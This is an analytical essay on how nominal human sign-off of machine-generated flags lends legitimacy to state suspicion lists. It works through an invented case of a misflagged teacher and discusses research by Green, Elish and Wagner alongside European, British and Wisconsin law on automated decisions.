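# Nominal human review as legitimation for automated surveillance and repression

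## What nominal human review is and what is claimed about it

Nominal human review is the approval of a machine's output by an official who rarely changes it. The official may lack the time or information to check the output, the authority to reject it, or a reason to do either. The approval is recorded, but people dispute whether it has any other effect.

The dispute matters most for suspicion lists, which are state records of people whom officials have marked for surveillance, questioning, detention, exclusion or attack because they think them dangerous or disloyal. States have long kept such lists. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, dates their huge recent expansion to the "war on terror" after 2001, and says people are usually listed through a court case, a police investigation, an informant, press and social media, or a tip from a foreign government. People can also be listed through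 software that scans messages or travel records and marks a person or a message as suspicious. A flag is such a mark before any official has acted on it, and the sign-off is the step at which an official approves or rejects the flag.

Governments offer human sign-off as the answer to worries about leaving such decisions to a computer. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes it as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy. The best-known case against it is Green (2022), *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Green argues that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies require, so the requirement legitimises flawed tools and shifts blame for their errors onto front-line staff. Green wrote mostly about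 courts, welfare offices and police departments, so applying the argument to secret lists of suspects requires separate evidence.

### One flag, from message to border

Suppose an interior ministry uses a language model to scan intercepted messages. A schoolteacher writes to a group chat about her brother's band: "Get everyone to the square on Friday, we're going to blow the roof off." The model scores the message 87 out of 100 for planned violence, and the system flags any message that scores above 80.

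The analyst who will see the flag had no say in setting the threshold at 80. An engineer at the supplier proposed it after a trial, and the head of the unit accepted it, partly because it produced about as many flags a day as the ministry wanted. The threshold largely determines how many harmless people end up in the queue. The head of the unit can change it, and so can the supplier if the ministry asks.

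The analyst's screen shows the flagged woman's name, her score and a short summary: "Subject urges group to assemble in central square on Friday. Refers to explosives." The model that produced the score also wrote the summary. The message itself is in another system. He can request it, but that takes a day, and he has several hundred flags to clear before his shift ends. If he rejected the flag, he would have to write a justification, which approving does not require, and his name would be on the file if she later did something terrible. He clicks approve after eleven seconds.

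The teacher is now on a suspicion list. Border police, transport police and a neighbouring state receive her entry overnight. It gives her name, a category ("extremism, risk of violence") and a note that an analyst has assessed the case, but not the score or the summary. Three weeks later an officer stops her at the airport. He can hold her or let her through, but he cannot delete the entry or look at the message, which he reasonably assumes somebody has already looked at. The one person who could easily clear the matter up does not know there is a problem.

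The case is invented but plausible. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (+972 Magazine, 2025) reported that Unit 8200 of the Israeli army was training a large language model on intelligence about Palestinians, partly so that it could "answer questions" about specific individuals. It was unclear at the time whether the army had deployed it. Agencies routinely share the data they hold. The Schengen Information System, the common database of European police and border authorities, is open to agencies in 31 countries, and according to Statewatch they searched it more than 15 billion times in 2024. At the end of that year it held over 195,000 alerts on people wanted for checks, questioning or surveillance. False entries can also spread across borders. Moroccan authorities labelled Muhamed Dihani, a campaigner for Western Saharan independence, a terrorist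 and sent data on him to Italy, which used it to refuse him a visa. He needed more than a decade to clear his name.

### When a review is nominal

The ministry could truthfully tell a court that no name goes on the list without an official's approval. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call someone in the analyst's position a gate, because the process produces nothing without his approval. They contrast this with a switch, a person who watches a process that runs by itself and can interrupt it. A mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it becomes, but clicking approve without exercising judgement is not oversight.

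So showing that a human was causally necessary does not defend the system. A better test is how many entries would change if a rule that approves every flag replaced the analyst. If almost none would, the review is nominal.

The seven policies in Green's survey that call for "meaningful" human input never define it precisely. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that the reviewer should have the authority and discretion to alter the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, take the relevant data into account, and do all this before the decision takes effect. The guidance concerns general data protection law, not police intelligence, but it works as a checklist. The analyst meets the criteria for timing and formal authority but not the one for data, because he never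 saw the message. Whether he has useful discretion depends on what happens to analysts who reject a lot of flags.

Baum and Laux also ask whether the reviewer could have reached the same judgement by independent means, which may be the most important question for suspicion lists. Everything the analyst believes about the teacher comes from two sentences that the model wrote, so his agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

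### Window-dressing and overload

Two histories can lead to the eleven-second click. In one, the ministry only ever wanted to be able to say that a person checks every name. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) coined the title of *Humanwashing*, on the model of "greenwashing", for language about humans in the loop that puts a system in the best possible light. In the other, the ministry hired its analysts in good faith and gave each of them forty flags a day, but the volume grew to four hundred each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how approving each decision, the strongest but slowest form of human control, "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, makes this more likely. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out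 that such over-reliance can occur even when a person keeps formal authority.

To prove window-dressing, a critic has to show what managers knew and wanted. Good evidence would be a memo recommending human sign-off as a way around the rules on automated decisions, a quota for approvals, or reprimands for analysts who reject too often. Green notes that laws restricting only "solely" automated decisions give agencies an incentive to add a token human reviewer. This incentive makes window-dressing plausible, but it isn't proof against any particular agency, because many agencies have it.

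When reviewers are overloaded, they spend fewer seconds on each flag over time as the queue lengthens, and the approval rate (the share of flags they accept) increases. If the unit then hires more reviewers, rejections should rise again. If they don't, overload was probably not the explanation.

Wilson and colleagues propose asking whether the human reviewer has any evident effect, and suspecting humanwashing where there is none. This test can detect empty review but not whether the emptiness was intended, since an exhausted analyst has no evident effect either. The ICO's draft impact assessment of May 2026 has the same limitation. It reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, but confusion could produce that inconsistency as easily as bad faith could.

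The most telling evidence is often what an agency does once it knows its reviewers are overloaded. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies: having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, requiring a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, keeping the workload down, and auditing a sample of approvals. If the ministry learns that its analysts approve nearly everything in eleven seconds and tries none of these, it has chosen to keep the review nominal, whatever it intended at the start.

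### What due process would give the teacher

Due process is the legal idea that the state must follow a fair procedure when it acts against someone. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that people about to lose their welfare payments were entitled to timely notice with reasons, and to an effective chance to answer by confronting adverse witnesses and presenting their own evidence. The decision-maker had to be impartial and state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2012) places similar duties on the Union's institutions and adds a right of access to one's file.

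Neither text is about suspicion lists, and an agency investigating a real bomber has an obvious reason not to notify him first. Still, the texts supply four things to look for: notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker.

The sign-off gives the teacher no notice, hearing or reasons. Even the border police received only a category. It only partly gives her an impartial decision-maker. The reviewer who approved the flag before it became an entry had no grudge against her, but he works for the agency that wants the names and heard from only one side.

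A conscientious analyst in his place would wait a day for the message and read it. He would almost certainly reject the flag, leaving the teacher far better off. But if he made an honest mistake and approved it, she would still have no notice, no reasons and no hearing. Careful review inside an agency is quality control. It doesn't give the person judged a part in the process, as due process does. The central question in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* is whether that person keeps any room to understand and question the decision.

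Legislation can let human review replace telling people about a decision and letting them contest it. Under the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018*, whose amended rules for law enforcement came fully into force in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". If such a decision has a significant adverse effect on someone, the authority must inform them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These four duties would not arise if an analyst's click counted as meaningful involvement. Even if it didn't count, the authority could set the duties aside where, for example, preventing crime or safeguarding national security required it, as long as it promptly reconsidered the decision with meaningful human involvement. The authority could then have a second official review the file instead of telling the person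 anything.

### Five claims that could come apart

Critics tend to present the case against nominal review as a single argument. It contains at least five claims, and some could be true while others are false:

1. The machine in effect decides.
2. The sign-off makes the decision look legitimate, or count as lawful.
3. Blame for errors moves to the reviewer.
4. Lists become easier to expand.
5. Lists become harder to contest.

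A high approval rate is weak evidence that the machine decides, though it is the figure people usually cite. If 99 flags in 100 were correct, a careful reviewer would approve 99. The rate counts against reviewers only when combined with an estimate of how many flags are wrong, and because dangerous people are rare, even an accurate model can produce mostly false flags. A much better test is to add flags known to be false to the queue and count how many become entries. Logs of how long reviewers spent and whether they opened the underlying message also help. If reviewers caught most of the planted errors, that would seriously undermine the claim that the machine decides. Frequent rejections would also count against the claim, but they would not show that review works as a safeguard, since Green cites a good deal of research in which people override algorithms and make the results worse.

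The claim that nominal human review confers legitimacy needs evidence about both the law and public perception, because a sign-off might satisfy judges but not the public, or the public but not judges. Statutes and judgments show whether a sign-off makes a decision count as lawful. The legal claim fails if courts look past the sign-off to whether the reviewer actually considered the decision. Perceived legitimacy is how far people regard a decision as proper and feel they should accept it, whether or not it is lawful or correct. Survey experiments can measure this by describing the same decision with and without a human reviewer.

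The claim about blame is that human reviewers become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. One of Green's examples comes from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Green grants that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. Because a blamed reviewer may deserve some of the blame, supporting the claim requires cases where reviewers were blamed more than their control justified. Experiments can test for this by holding the error fixed and varying how much power the reviewer had to prevent it. Disciplinary records can show whether anyone who set a threshold was ever punished for it. The claim would be wrong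 if ministers, commanders or suppliers regularly faced consequences. When a list is secret, an error may also go undiscovered, so nobody is blamed for it.

Simple arithmetic makes the claim about expansion plausible. An analyst who spends twenty minutes on each flag gets through 24 in an eight-hour day, while one who spends twenty seconds gets through 1,440. Nominal review therefore removes the limit that real review places on how fast a list can grow. Growth alone is weak evidence for the claim, though, because lists also grow for other reasons. Statewatch cites cheaper surveillance, governments that want to use counter-terrorism powers against their opponents, and a 2017 UN Security Council resolution obliging states to develop watchlists. Stronger evidence would be a list that grew in step with its flags while the number of reviewers stayed the same, or officials who cited the sign-off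 when they asked for a lower threshold or a new category of suspect. A list that stopped growing because its reviewers ran out of hours would be evidence against the claim.

The claim that the sign-off makes a listing harder to contest is the hardest to isolate, because people struggled to challenge these lists before software was involved. A commentary in Just Security describes watchlisting practices that give people no reasons for their listing and no meaningful opportunity to challenge it. Secrecy alone is enough to cause this, so anyone who blames the sign-off has to show that it adds its own obstacle. An agency might answer a complaint about the software by pointing to the analyst, and a complaint about the analyst by producing a log that reads "approved". A judge might defer to the listing because an official had assessed it. But the sign-off could also help the teacher, because an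 analyst, unlike a model, can testify, and her lawyer could ask him what he saw and how long he looked.

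## Arguments that human sign-off lends legitimacy to automated decisions

Most of the theories that critics use against nominal review come from studies of nuclear reactors, airliners, driverless cars and welfare offices. Some explain who takes the blame after a system fails, and others explain why outsiders accept a system before anything has visibly gone wrong. Some apply better than others to a secret list of suspects, which differs from a nuclear reactor in relevant ways.

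### Blame after an accident

The moral crumple zone is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that in an automated system the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, whether by accident or by design.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No gauge showed the operators the coolant level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a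 front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that without "human failures" this would have been a minor incident.

The second is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. By then the angle was so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back on. American news reports led with the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

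Elish accepts that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes, but argues that they took more of the blame than their degree of control justified. Her evidence is press coverage and official reports on a few well-known accidents, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) adds a case from inside a state agency. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The navigation system had let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without noticing, because the on-screen notice was tiny. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. Nobody who developed or deployed the system is known to have faced consequences. The captain was not junior staff, so the nearest human is not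 always the lowest-ranking one.

Elish also gives a counterexample, which is the most useful part of her article for judging how far the idea applies to surveillance. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only about two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

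A false entry on a suspicion list causes no visible accident. A schoolteacher misses a flight, and neither she nor the analyst who approved her flag finds out why. But if an analyst clears a man who later carries out a bombing, reporters and an inquiry follow, and the inquiry will find a file with the analyst's name on it. Analysts can foresee this, and can also see that nobody is likely to ask about the harmless people whose flags they approved. The threat of blame may therefore have most of its effect before any attack, by making approval the safe choice. This inference goes beyond anything Elish found, and it would be wrong if agencies punished false approvals as readily as missed attacks.

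### A human face on an automated process

Blame cannot explain why people accept a list while its errors stay hidden. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, come closer, because they ask whether it matters that a human *appears* to be in the loop, regardless of whether one is. They count a person as in the loop only if that person has some meaningful influence over particular cases. This gives four combinations:

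| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity (a traditional court) | Skeuomorphic humanity (a clerk who can only repeat the rules) |
| **No human appears to be involved** | Faux automation (hidden workers who moderate social media) | Full automation (a lottery) |

A skeuomorph is a design feature kept as decoration after losing its function, like the shutter click on a phone camera. In skeuomorphic humanity, the decoration is a person. The paper's example is a clerk at an American vehicle registration office who turns a driver away for showing his insurance card on his phone when the rules require paper. The clerk may agree that this is silly but has no power to make an exception.

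Brennan-Marquez and colleagues see two harms. The driver wastes effort arguing, because the presence of a person suggests that a good argument might work. The public also loses the chance to decide whether this kind of decision should be automated, because it doesn't know that it already is.

The harm to the individual depends on a face-to-face meeting, and the teacher never meets the analyst. She meets the border officer, who is much closer to the clerk because he can't remove the entry. The analyst's apparent judgement is meant for foreign police who read that "an analyst has assessed the case", and perhaps for a judge or a parliamentary committee. The harm to public debate therefore applies more readily to this case. A committee that hears that an analyst approves every name will probably ask how many analysts there are and who trains them, but it has little reason to ask who set the threshold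 at 80. Still, a committee with real access could dispel the illusion of judgement with one request for the approval rate and the time spent per flag.

The analyst also differs from the clerk because he could click reject. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues concede that influence comes in degrees and that their table oversimplifies this. A reviewer might examine cases honestly in a quiet month and not at all in a busy one, and an outsider would see no difference.

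They also defend some uses of a human face purely for show. A patient may prefer to hear a grave prognosis from a doctor even if a machine made it, and a care robot that seems human may comfort someone who is old and ill. Judges must step aside even when they only appear biased, because public faith in the courts matters in itself. But in the medical cases, the person who sees the human face benefits from it, whereas the teacher gains nothing from having the analyst's name on her file.

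### Quasi-automation at the border

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" for an otherwise fully automated system in which people act as a basic rubber stamp. One of his three cases, European police screening of air passengers, is close to a suspicion list. Police software analyses passenger name records, the data travellers supply when booking a flight, sometimes combined with social media data bought from private companies. It estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to a criminal group, and the police decide how high the estimate must be before they check someone.

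In theory an officer can ignore the software. Wagner thinks this highly unlikely because police use the searches to find out whether the software is targeting the right people. Even a search that turns up nothing is therefore useful, and an officer who skipped passengers he thought harmless would undermine the test.

Part of this account rests on conversations with people who know these schemes. The one hard number comes from Frontex, the EU's border agency, which says a guard has on average twelve seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That average covers everyone in the passport queue, not just people whom software has flagged, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

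Wagner does find a partial counterweight. Some officers can adjust the software, for instance by adding "ticket paid in cash" as a variable and seeing whether they catch more smugglers. That works because a search for drugs shows whether the suspicion was right. An entry for "extremism, risk of violence" usually can't be checked this way, because if the teacher never does anything violent, the ministry can conclude either that the model was wrong about her or that watching her worked.

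The other two cases concern driverless cars and Facebook. A driver needs around ten seconds to regain basic control from an autopilot and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control, which is too slow for most emergencies. Wagner argues that the driver is there to reassure the public and to bear liability. Facebook's moderators had a few seconds for each post, and software decided which complaints reached them. Wagner suspects that part of their job was to give the impression that humans were in charge.

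Wagner draws seven criteria from these cases. A system is more likely to be quasi-automated if its reviewers have little time, poor qualifications, weak support or incomplete information, if they must adapt to the system rather than the system to them, and if they lack the authority to change decisions or rarely use it. Heavy personal liability is also a warning sign. Although it might be expected to make reviewers careful, Wagner takes it as a hint that the organisation put them there to bear the liability.

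The demand that reviewers regularly disagree is the weakest of the seven, because a ministry could meet it with a quota of rejections without anyone reading the messages. Green objects to such demands for a different reason, arguing that if officials have to overrule a tool routinely because nobody trusts it, the agency should improve the tool or stop using it.

Wagner objects that the law assigns fault to either a human or a machine. Rules for solely automated decisions stop applying once a person is involved, and that person then becomes responsible for a result the machine largely determined. He would extend those rules to quasi-automation. He also points to European aviation law, which since 2014 has called for a "just culture" in which front-line staff are not punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training, though they can be punished for gross negligence.

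### Green's argument, step by step

Green makes the fullest version of the case. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. Governments ask for both algorithms and officials because they want the consistency of one and the flexibility of the other. Green argues that officials can't do the checking, and that requiring it anyway gives legislators and the public a false sense of security and shields the agency leaders and vendors who chose the tool.

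The claim that officials can't check automated decisions rests partly on experiments and partly on the old observation that an agency buys a machine because it outperforms people, then asks the same people to check its work. That observation doesn't settle the question, because officials who are worse judges than the machine can still catch its mistakes if they look at different evidence.

Suppose a model scans a million messages and flags 100, of which 95 are harmless. An analyst then reads each flagged message. He is much less accurate than the model. He mistakes one harmless message in five for a threat, so he would have flagged about 200,000 messages if he had scanned the whole million. But he still clears 76 of the 95 people who sent harmless messages, leaving 19. If he also misses one real threat in five, he loses one of the five that the model found, and the ministry ends up with 23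 names instead of 100.

The calculation depends on the analyst's errors being unrelated to the model's, which is plausible if he reads the messages but not if he reads the model's summaries of them. Green himself notes one evaluation that runs counter to the research on harmful overrides, in which staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of its errors. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it fairly describes reviewers who see only what the machine shows them.

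The evidence that oversight creates a false sense of security is thinner. Green mostly quotes agencies, vendors and courts. The Allegheny County department wrote that its tool had few if any unintended adverse effects, given workers' willingness to use their own discretion. The maker of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, admitted that the program makes mistakes and said staff should override it where appropriate. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores as long as they kept their discretion. These passages show that institutions offer human judgement as a reason to accept the tools, but not that anyone would have refused the tools without it. A county might have bought its tool simply because it was cheap. A case in which a council rejected a system, then accepted it once human sign-off was added, would be much better evidence.

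Green also argues that even perfect reviewers would legitimise systems that are unjust when they work as intended, and would make it harder to argue that an agency shouldn't have them. This may be the most important argument for political repression. If the category on the teacher's file were "organises unauthorised gatherings" instead of "risk of violence", a conscientious analyst who read the whole message would approve the flag, and he would be right, because she did tell people to come to the square. Worrying about false flags and hasty clicks assumes that the people the list is meant to contain ought to be on it. If they shouldn't be, better review only gives the ministry a more accurate list of its critics.

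Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the decision is suitable for one. The case for an algorithm gets weaker the more the decision depends on individual circumstances and the less trustworthy the algorithm is. Where both problems are present, Green would have people decide alone, and he would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. An agency that wanted human reviewers would have to show by experiment that they improve decisions, ideally testing laypeople first and then the officials who would do the work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a rule of this kind in 2018 that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

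An interior ministry could run the experiments without revealing any names, but public approval is harder to get. A closed committee could stand in for the public, but it would depend on what the ministry told it, and committees can rubber-stamp too. A committee's approval carries more weight than an analyst's click, so nominal approval from a committee would do more damage. A state that keeps lists of its opponents may also have no independent body to ask.

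### Praising the machine and pointing to the human

Green also describes how agencies take credit for an algorithm's benefits while avoiding accountability for its flaws. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive, and promotes it as objective and precise. When critics raise the algorithm's limitations, the service describes it as only a "second opinion" that a human must review.

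After the wrongful arrest in the Detroit facial recognition case, representatives of all three companies behind the system also blamed the people who had used it. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, yet told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". With an error rate that high, the department depended on investigators to catch the system's mistakes, and its leaders knew this when they kept the system in use.

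An agency can praise a machine's accuracy and ask humans to check it without contradicting itself, as the arithmetic about the million messages shows. But once the agency knows how things turned out, it can choose whether to mention the machine's accuracy or the human check.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) argue in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that people commit a distinct wrong, agency laundering, when they enlist a technology or process to act for them and let it keep others from demanding that they account for bad results. Their examples include criminal risk scores.

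Unlike the moral crumple zone, laundering doesn't require a scapegoat. Suppose the head of the unit answers every question about the list by saying that the model selects and an analyst approves. Nobody has blamed the analyst, but the head hasn't explained why she accepted a threshold of 80 rather than 95, and nobody has asked. Laundering therefore describes secret lists better than the crumple zone does, because errors on those lists seldom come out. The charge of laundering would fail if the head disclosed the threshold to the people entitled to question her and defended it.

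### The MABA-MABA trap

Legislators may also add a human reviewer in good faith. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap" for lawmakers, named after the "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At" lists that engineers have used since the 1950s to divide work between people and machines. Combining the two can create faults that neither had alone, but lawmakers may expect the combination to have both the speed and consistency of machines and people's understanding of context. For example, a driver is better than an autopilot at dealing with strange debris on the road, but in sixteen known cases Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than a second before a crash, which left the driver too little time to respond.

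The interior ministry used the model for scanning and relied on the analyst to consider the context, but then built a screen that hid the context from him.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say what the human is for, though they take no collective position on whether people or machines should make any given decision. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility, slowing things down, and serving as proof that something has been done. The analyst corrects few errors and gives no reasons when he approves, but he does serve as proof and as someone to hold responsible. If the ministry had to declare that his role was to correct errors, outsiders could at least ask how many he had corrected.

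The same paper describes how a human reviewer can protect a decision from legal challenge without deceiving anyone. Most successful lawsuits over American government algorithms have attacked the procedure. Teachers in Texas, for example, successfully argued that secret software used to evaluate them violated due process. Having a human in the process makes such claims harder to bring, so agencies have a strong incentive to include one, even if that person does very little.

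### Refusal, leaks and delay

The serious case for keeping even badly placed officials involved starts with the value of judging people individually, which Green grants. Rules treat like cases alike, but no one can write a rule for every situation in advance. For example, "blow the roof off" is probably harmless when a musician's sister says it, but may be a threat from a man who has been stockpiling fertiliser. An official who can tell the difference makes the decision fairer, so any legitimacy he adds is deserved.

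Even mediocre human review can produce fewer errors than none. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and, if they didn't respond, began to seize their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a human had reviewed the case. This was not an experiment, so the cases that reached a reviewer may have been different to begin with. An error rate of 44 per cent is still appalling, but review was more than a formality for the people it spared from a false accusation.

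Officials can also refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly. A ruler who needs hundreds of analysts has to keep them all willing, and any one of them might talk. The legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter fear losing this check if officials are replaced with software that carries out orders without moral objection.

Nominal review preserves very little individual judgement, which requires time and the original message, but it does preserve some capacity to refuse. The analyst can't tell that the teacher's flag is wrong, but after a few weeks he may notice that an unusual number of the names belong to teachers and trade unionists. Because no name goes on the list without an approval, an arrangement Baum and Laux call a gate, he and his colleagues could stop the list growing by refusing to click. If the ministry changed the default so that flags went through unless someone rejected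 them within a day, refusing to click would achieve nothing. Delay is the easiest kind of friction to defeat, because a supervisor who counts cleared flags will spot a slow analyst the same afternoon.

Leaking is the safeguard that best survives nominal review, because an analyst needs no authority over a case to describe the system. Even someone who spends eleven seconds on each flag knows how many there are, what the screens show and what happens to colleagues who reject too many. Replacing him with a rule that approved every flag would hardly change the list, but it would leave one fewer person able to describe the system. He also has to think there is something worth reporting. Green cites research in which automation weakened operators' sense of control, responsibility and moral agency. An analyst who believes that the model made the decision, and that the border police will check it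 again, may feel no guilt that would prompt him to leak.

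## Laws and rulings that make legality depend on a human reviewer

European data protection law protects people against automated decisions mainly when no human took part in them. An analyst's approval can therefore change which legal rules apply to a listing even if it never changes who is on the list. Regulators and judges have to decide how much a reviewer must do for a decision to count as having human involvement, and their answers differ considerably.

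### What the word "solely" does

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation must also disclose that it uses automated decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". It can use sensitive data, such as political opinions, only in limited cases.

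As with the British rules for police, these extra duties no longer apply once a human takes a real part in the decision, and the person affected keeps only ordinary rights, such as asking for a copy of their data. This creates the loophole that Green warned about. Someone turned down by a machine can demand human intervention as a remedy, but an organisation that has a reviewer sign beforehand doesn't owe that remedy or the explanation.

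In the EU, police work falls under the Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides appropriate safeguards. The only safeguard the article names is the right to human intervention.

Neither law applies to national security, which the EU's treaties leave to its member states. The schoolteacher's position therefore depends on who employs the analyst. If he works for the police, Article 11 applies and someone could dispute whether his click was enough. If he does the same job for a security service, she has only whatever protection her own country's law provides.

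### Token gestures

Regulators have tried to stop organisations from escaping these rules with a reviewer who does nothing. The ICO, the British regulator, requires human involvement to be "active and not just a token gesture" in its guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* In a 2019 post, the ICO summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators. Under that guidance, reviewers should not "routinely" apply the machine's recommendation. They must weigh it up and interpret it, and they need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

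The analyst would probably fail this test, because he never sees the message and so has nothing to weigh the model's recommendation against. The harder problem is that the organisation itself first decides whether its reviewer counts. If it wrongly decides that he does, it won't tell people about their safeguards, and they won't know to ask. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO found that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. These were ordinary employers who were willing to talk to the regulator, and their rejected applicants at least knew that somebody had made a decision about them, whereas the teacher doesn't know that she is on a list.

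### Britain's two standards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect in February 2026, introduced the "no meaningful human involvement" test for decisions by the police and most other organisations. Anyone using the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate people or predict what they will do. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

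Most British organisations can therefore automate important decisions openly, as long as they inform people and let them respond. They no longer need a token reviewer to do this legally, though having one would still spare them those safeguards. The old restriction survives mostly for sensitive data, which includes political opinions. A police force can't make a solely automated decision based on such data unless the person consents or a law requires or authorises the decision. A force therefore has more to gain from a human reviewer when it lists activists than when it sends out speeding fines.

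The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to declare that review doesn't count if the reviewer never sees the underlying message, or that a trained analyst's approval always counts.

Britain's intelligence services have a separate and much lower standard. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The analyst has that opportunity several hundred times a shift. He could approve every flag for a year without reading one message, and the rules on automated decision-making would still not cover those decisions. A court might hold that eleven seconds and a two-sentence summary give him no real opportunity, but the wording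 gives little support for that reading.

For these agencies, then, nominal review satisfies the legal test. A police force using the same software and analyst would have to show that the analyst's involvement was meaningful.

### A judge's word in Wisconsin

The best-known American ruling on this question, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), accepted a judge's assurance that he had used his own judgement. The state said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from the risk program COMPAS, which rated him high on all three of its scales: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

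The same report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The trial judge nevertheless cited them when he refused probation, saying that the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment tools together suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences added up to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

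Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS scores in his sentencing denied him due process. The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check how the program had weighed the facts about him. The scores also described groups of similar offenders, but he was entitled to an individual sentence. A psychologist testified for him that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

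The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, holding that judges may consider the scores if they are not the determining factor and the judge explains which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing scores must carry a written warning that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies raise questions about racial bias, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin and that its makers didn't design it for sentencing. In a separate opinion, the chief justice added that a judge may "consider" the scores but may not "rely" on them.

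That distinction seems difficult to enforce. The evidence that the trial judge had not relied on the scores came largely from the judge himself, who said after Loomis challenged the sentence that he would have imposed the same one without them. The Supreme Court concluded that he had given them "little or no weight", although he had cited them in court as a reason for refusing probation. The limits on use are also unclear. Judges may not use the scores to determine whether someone goes to prison, but they may consider them when assessing whether he can live safely in the community under supervision, which for many defendants is nearly the same question.

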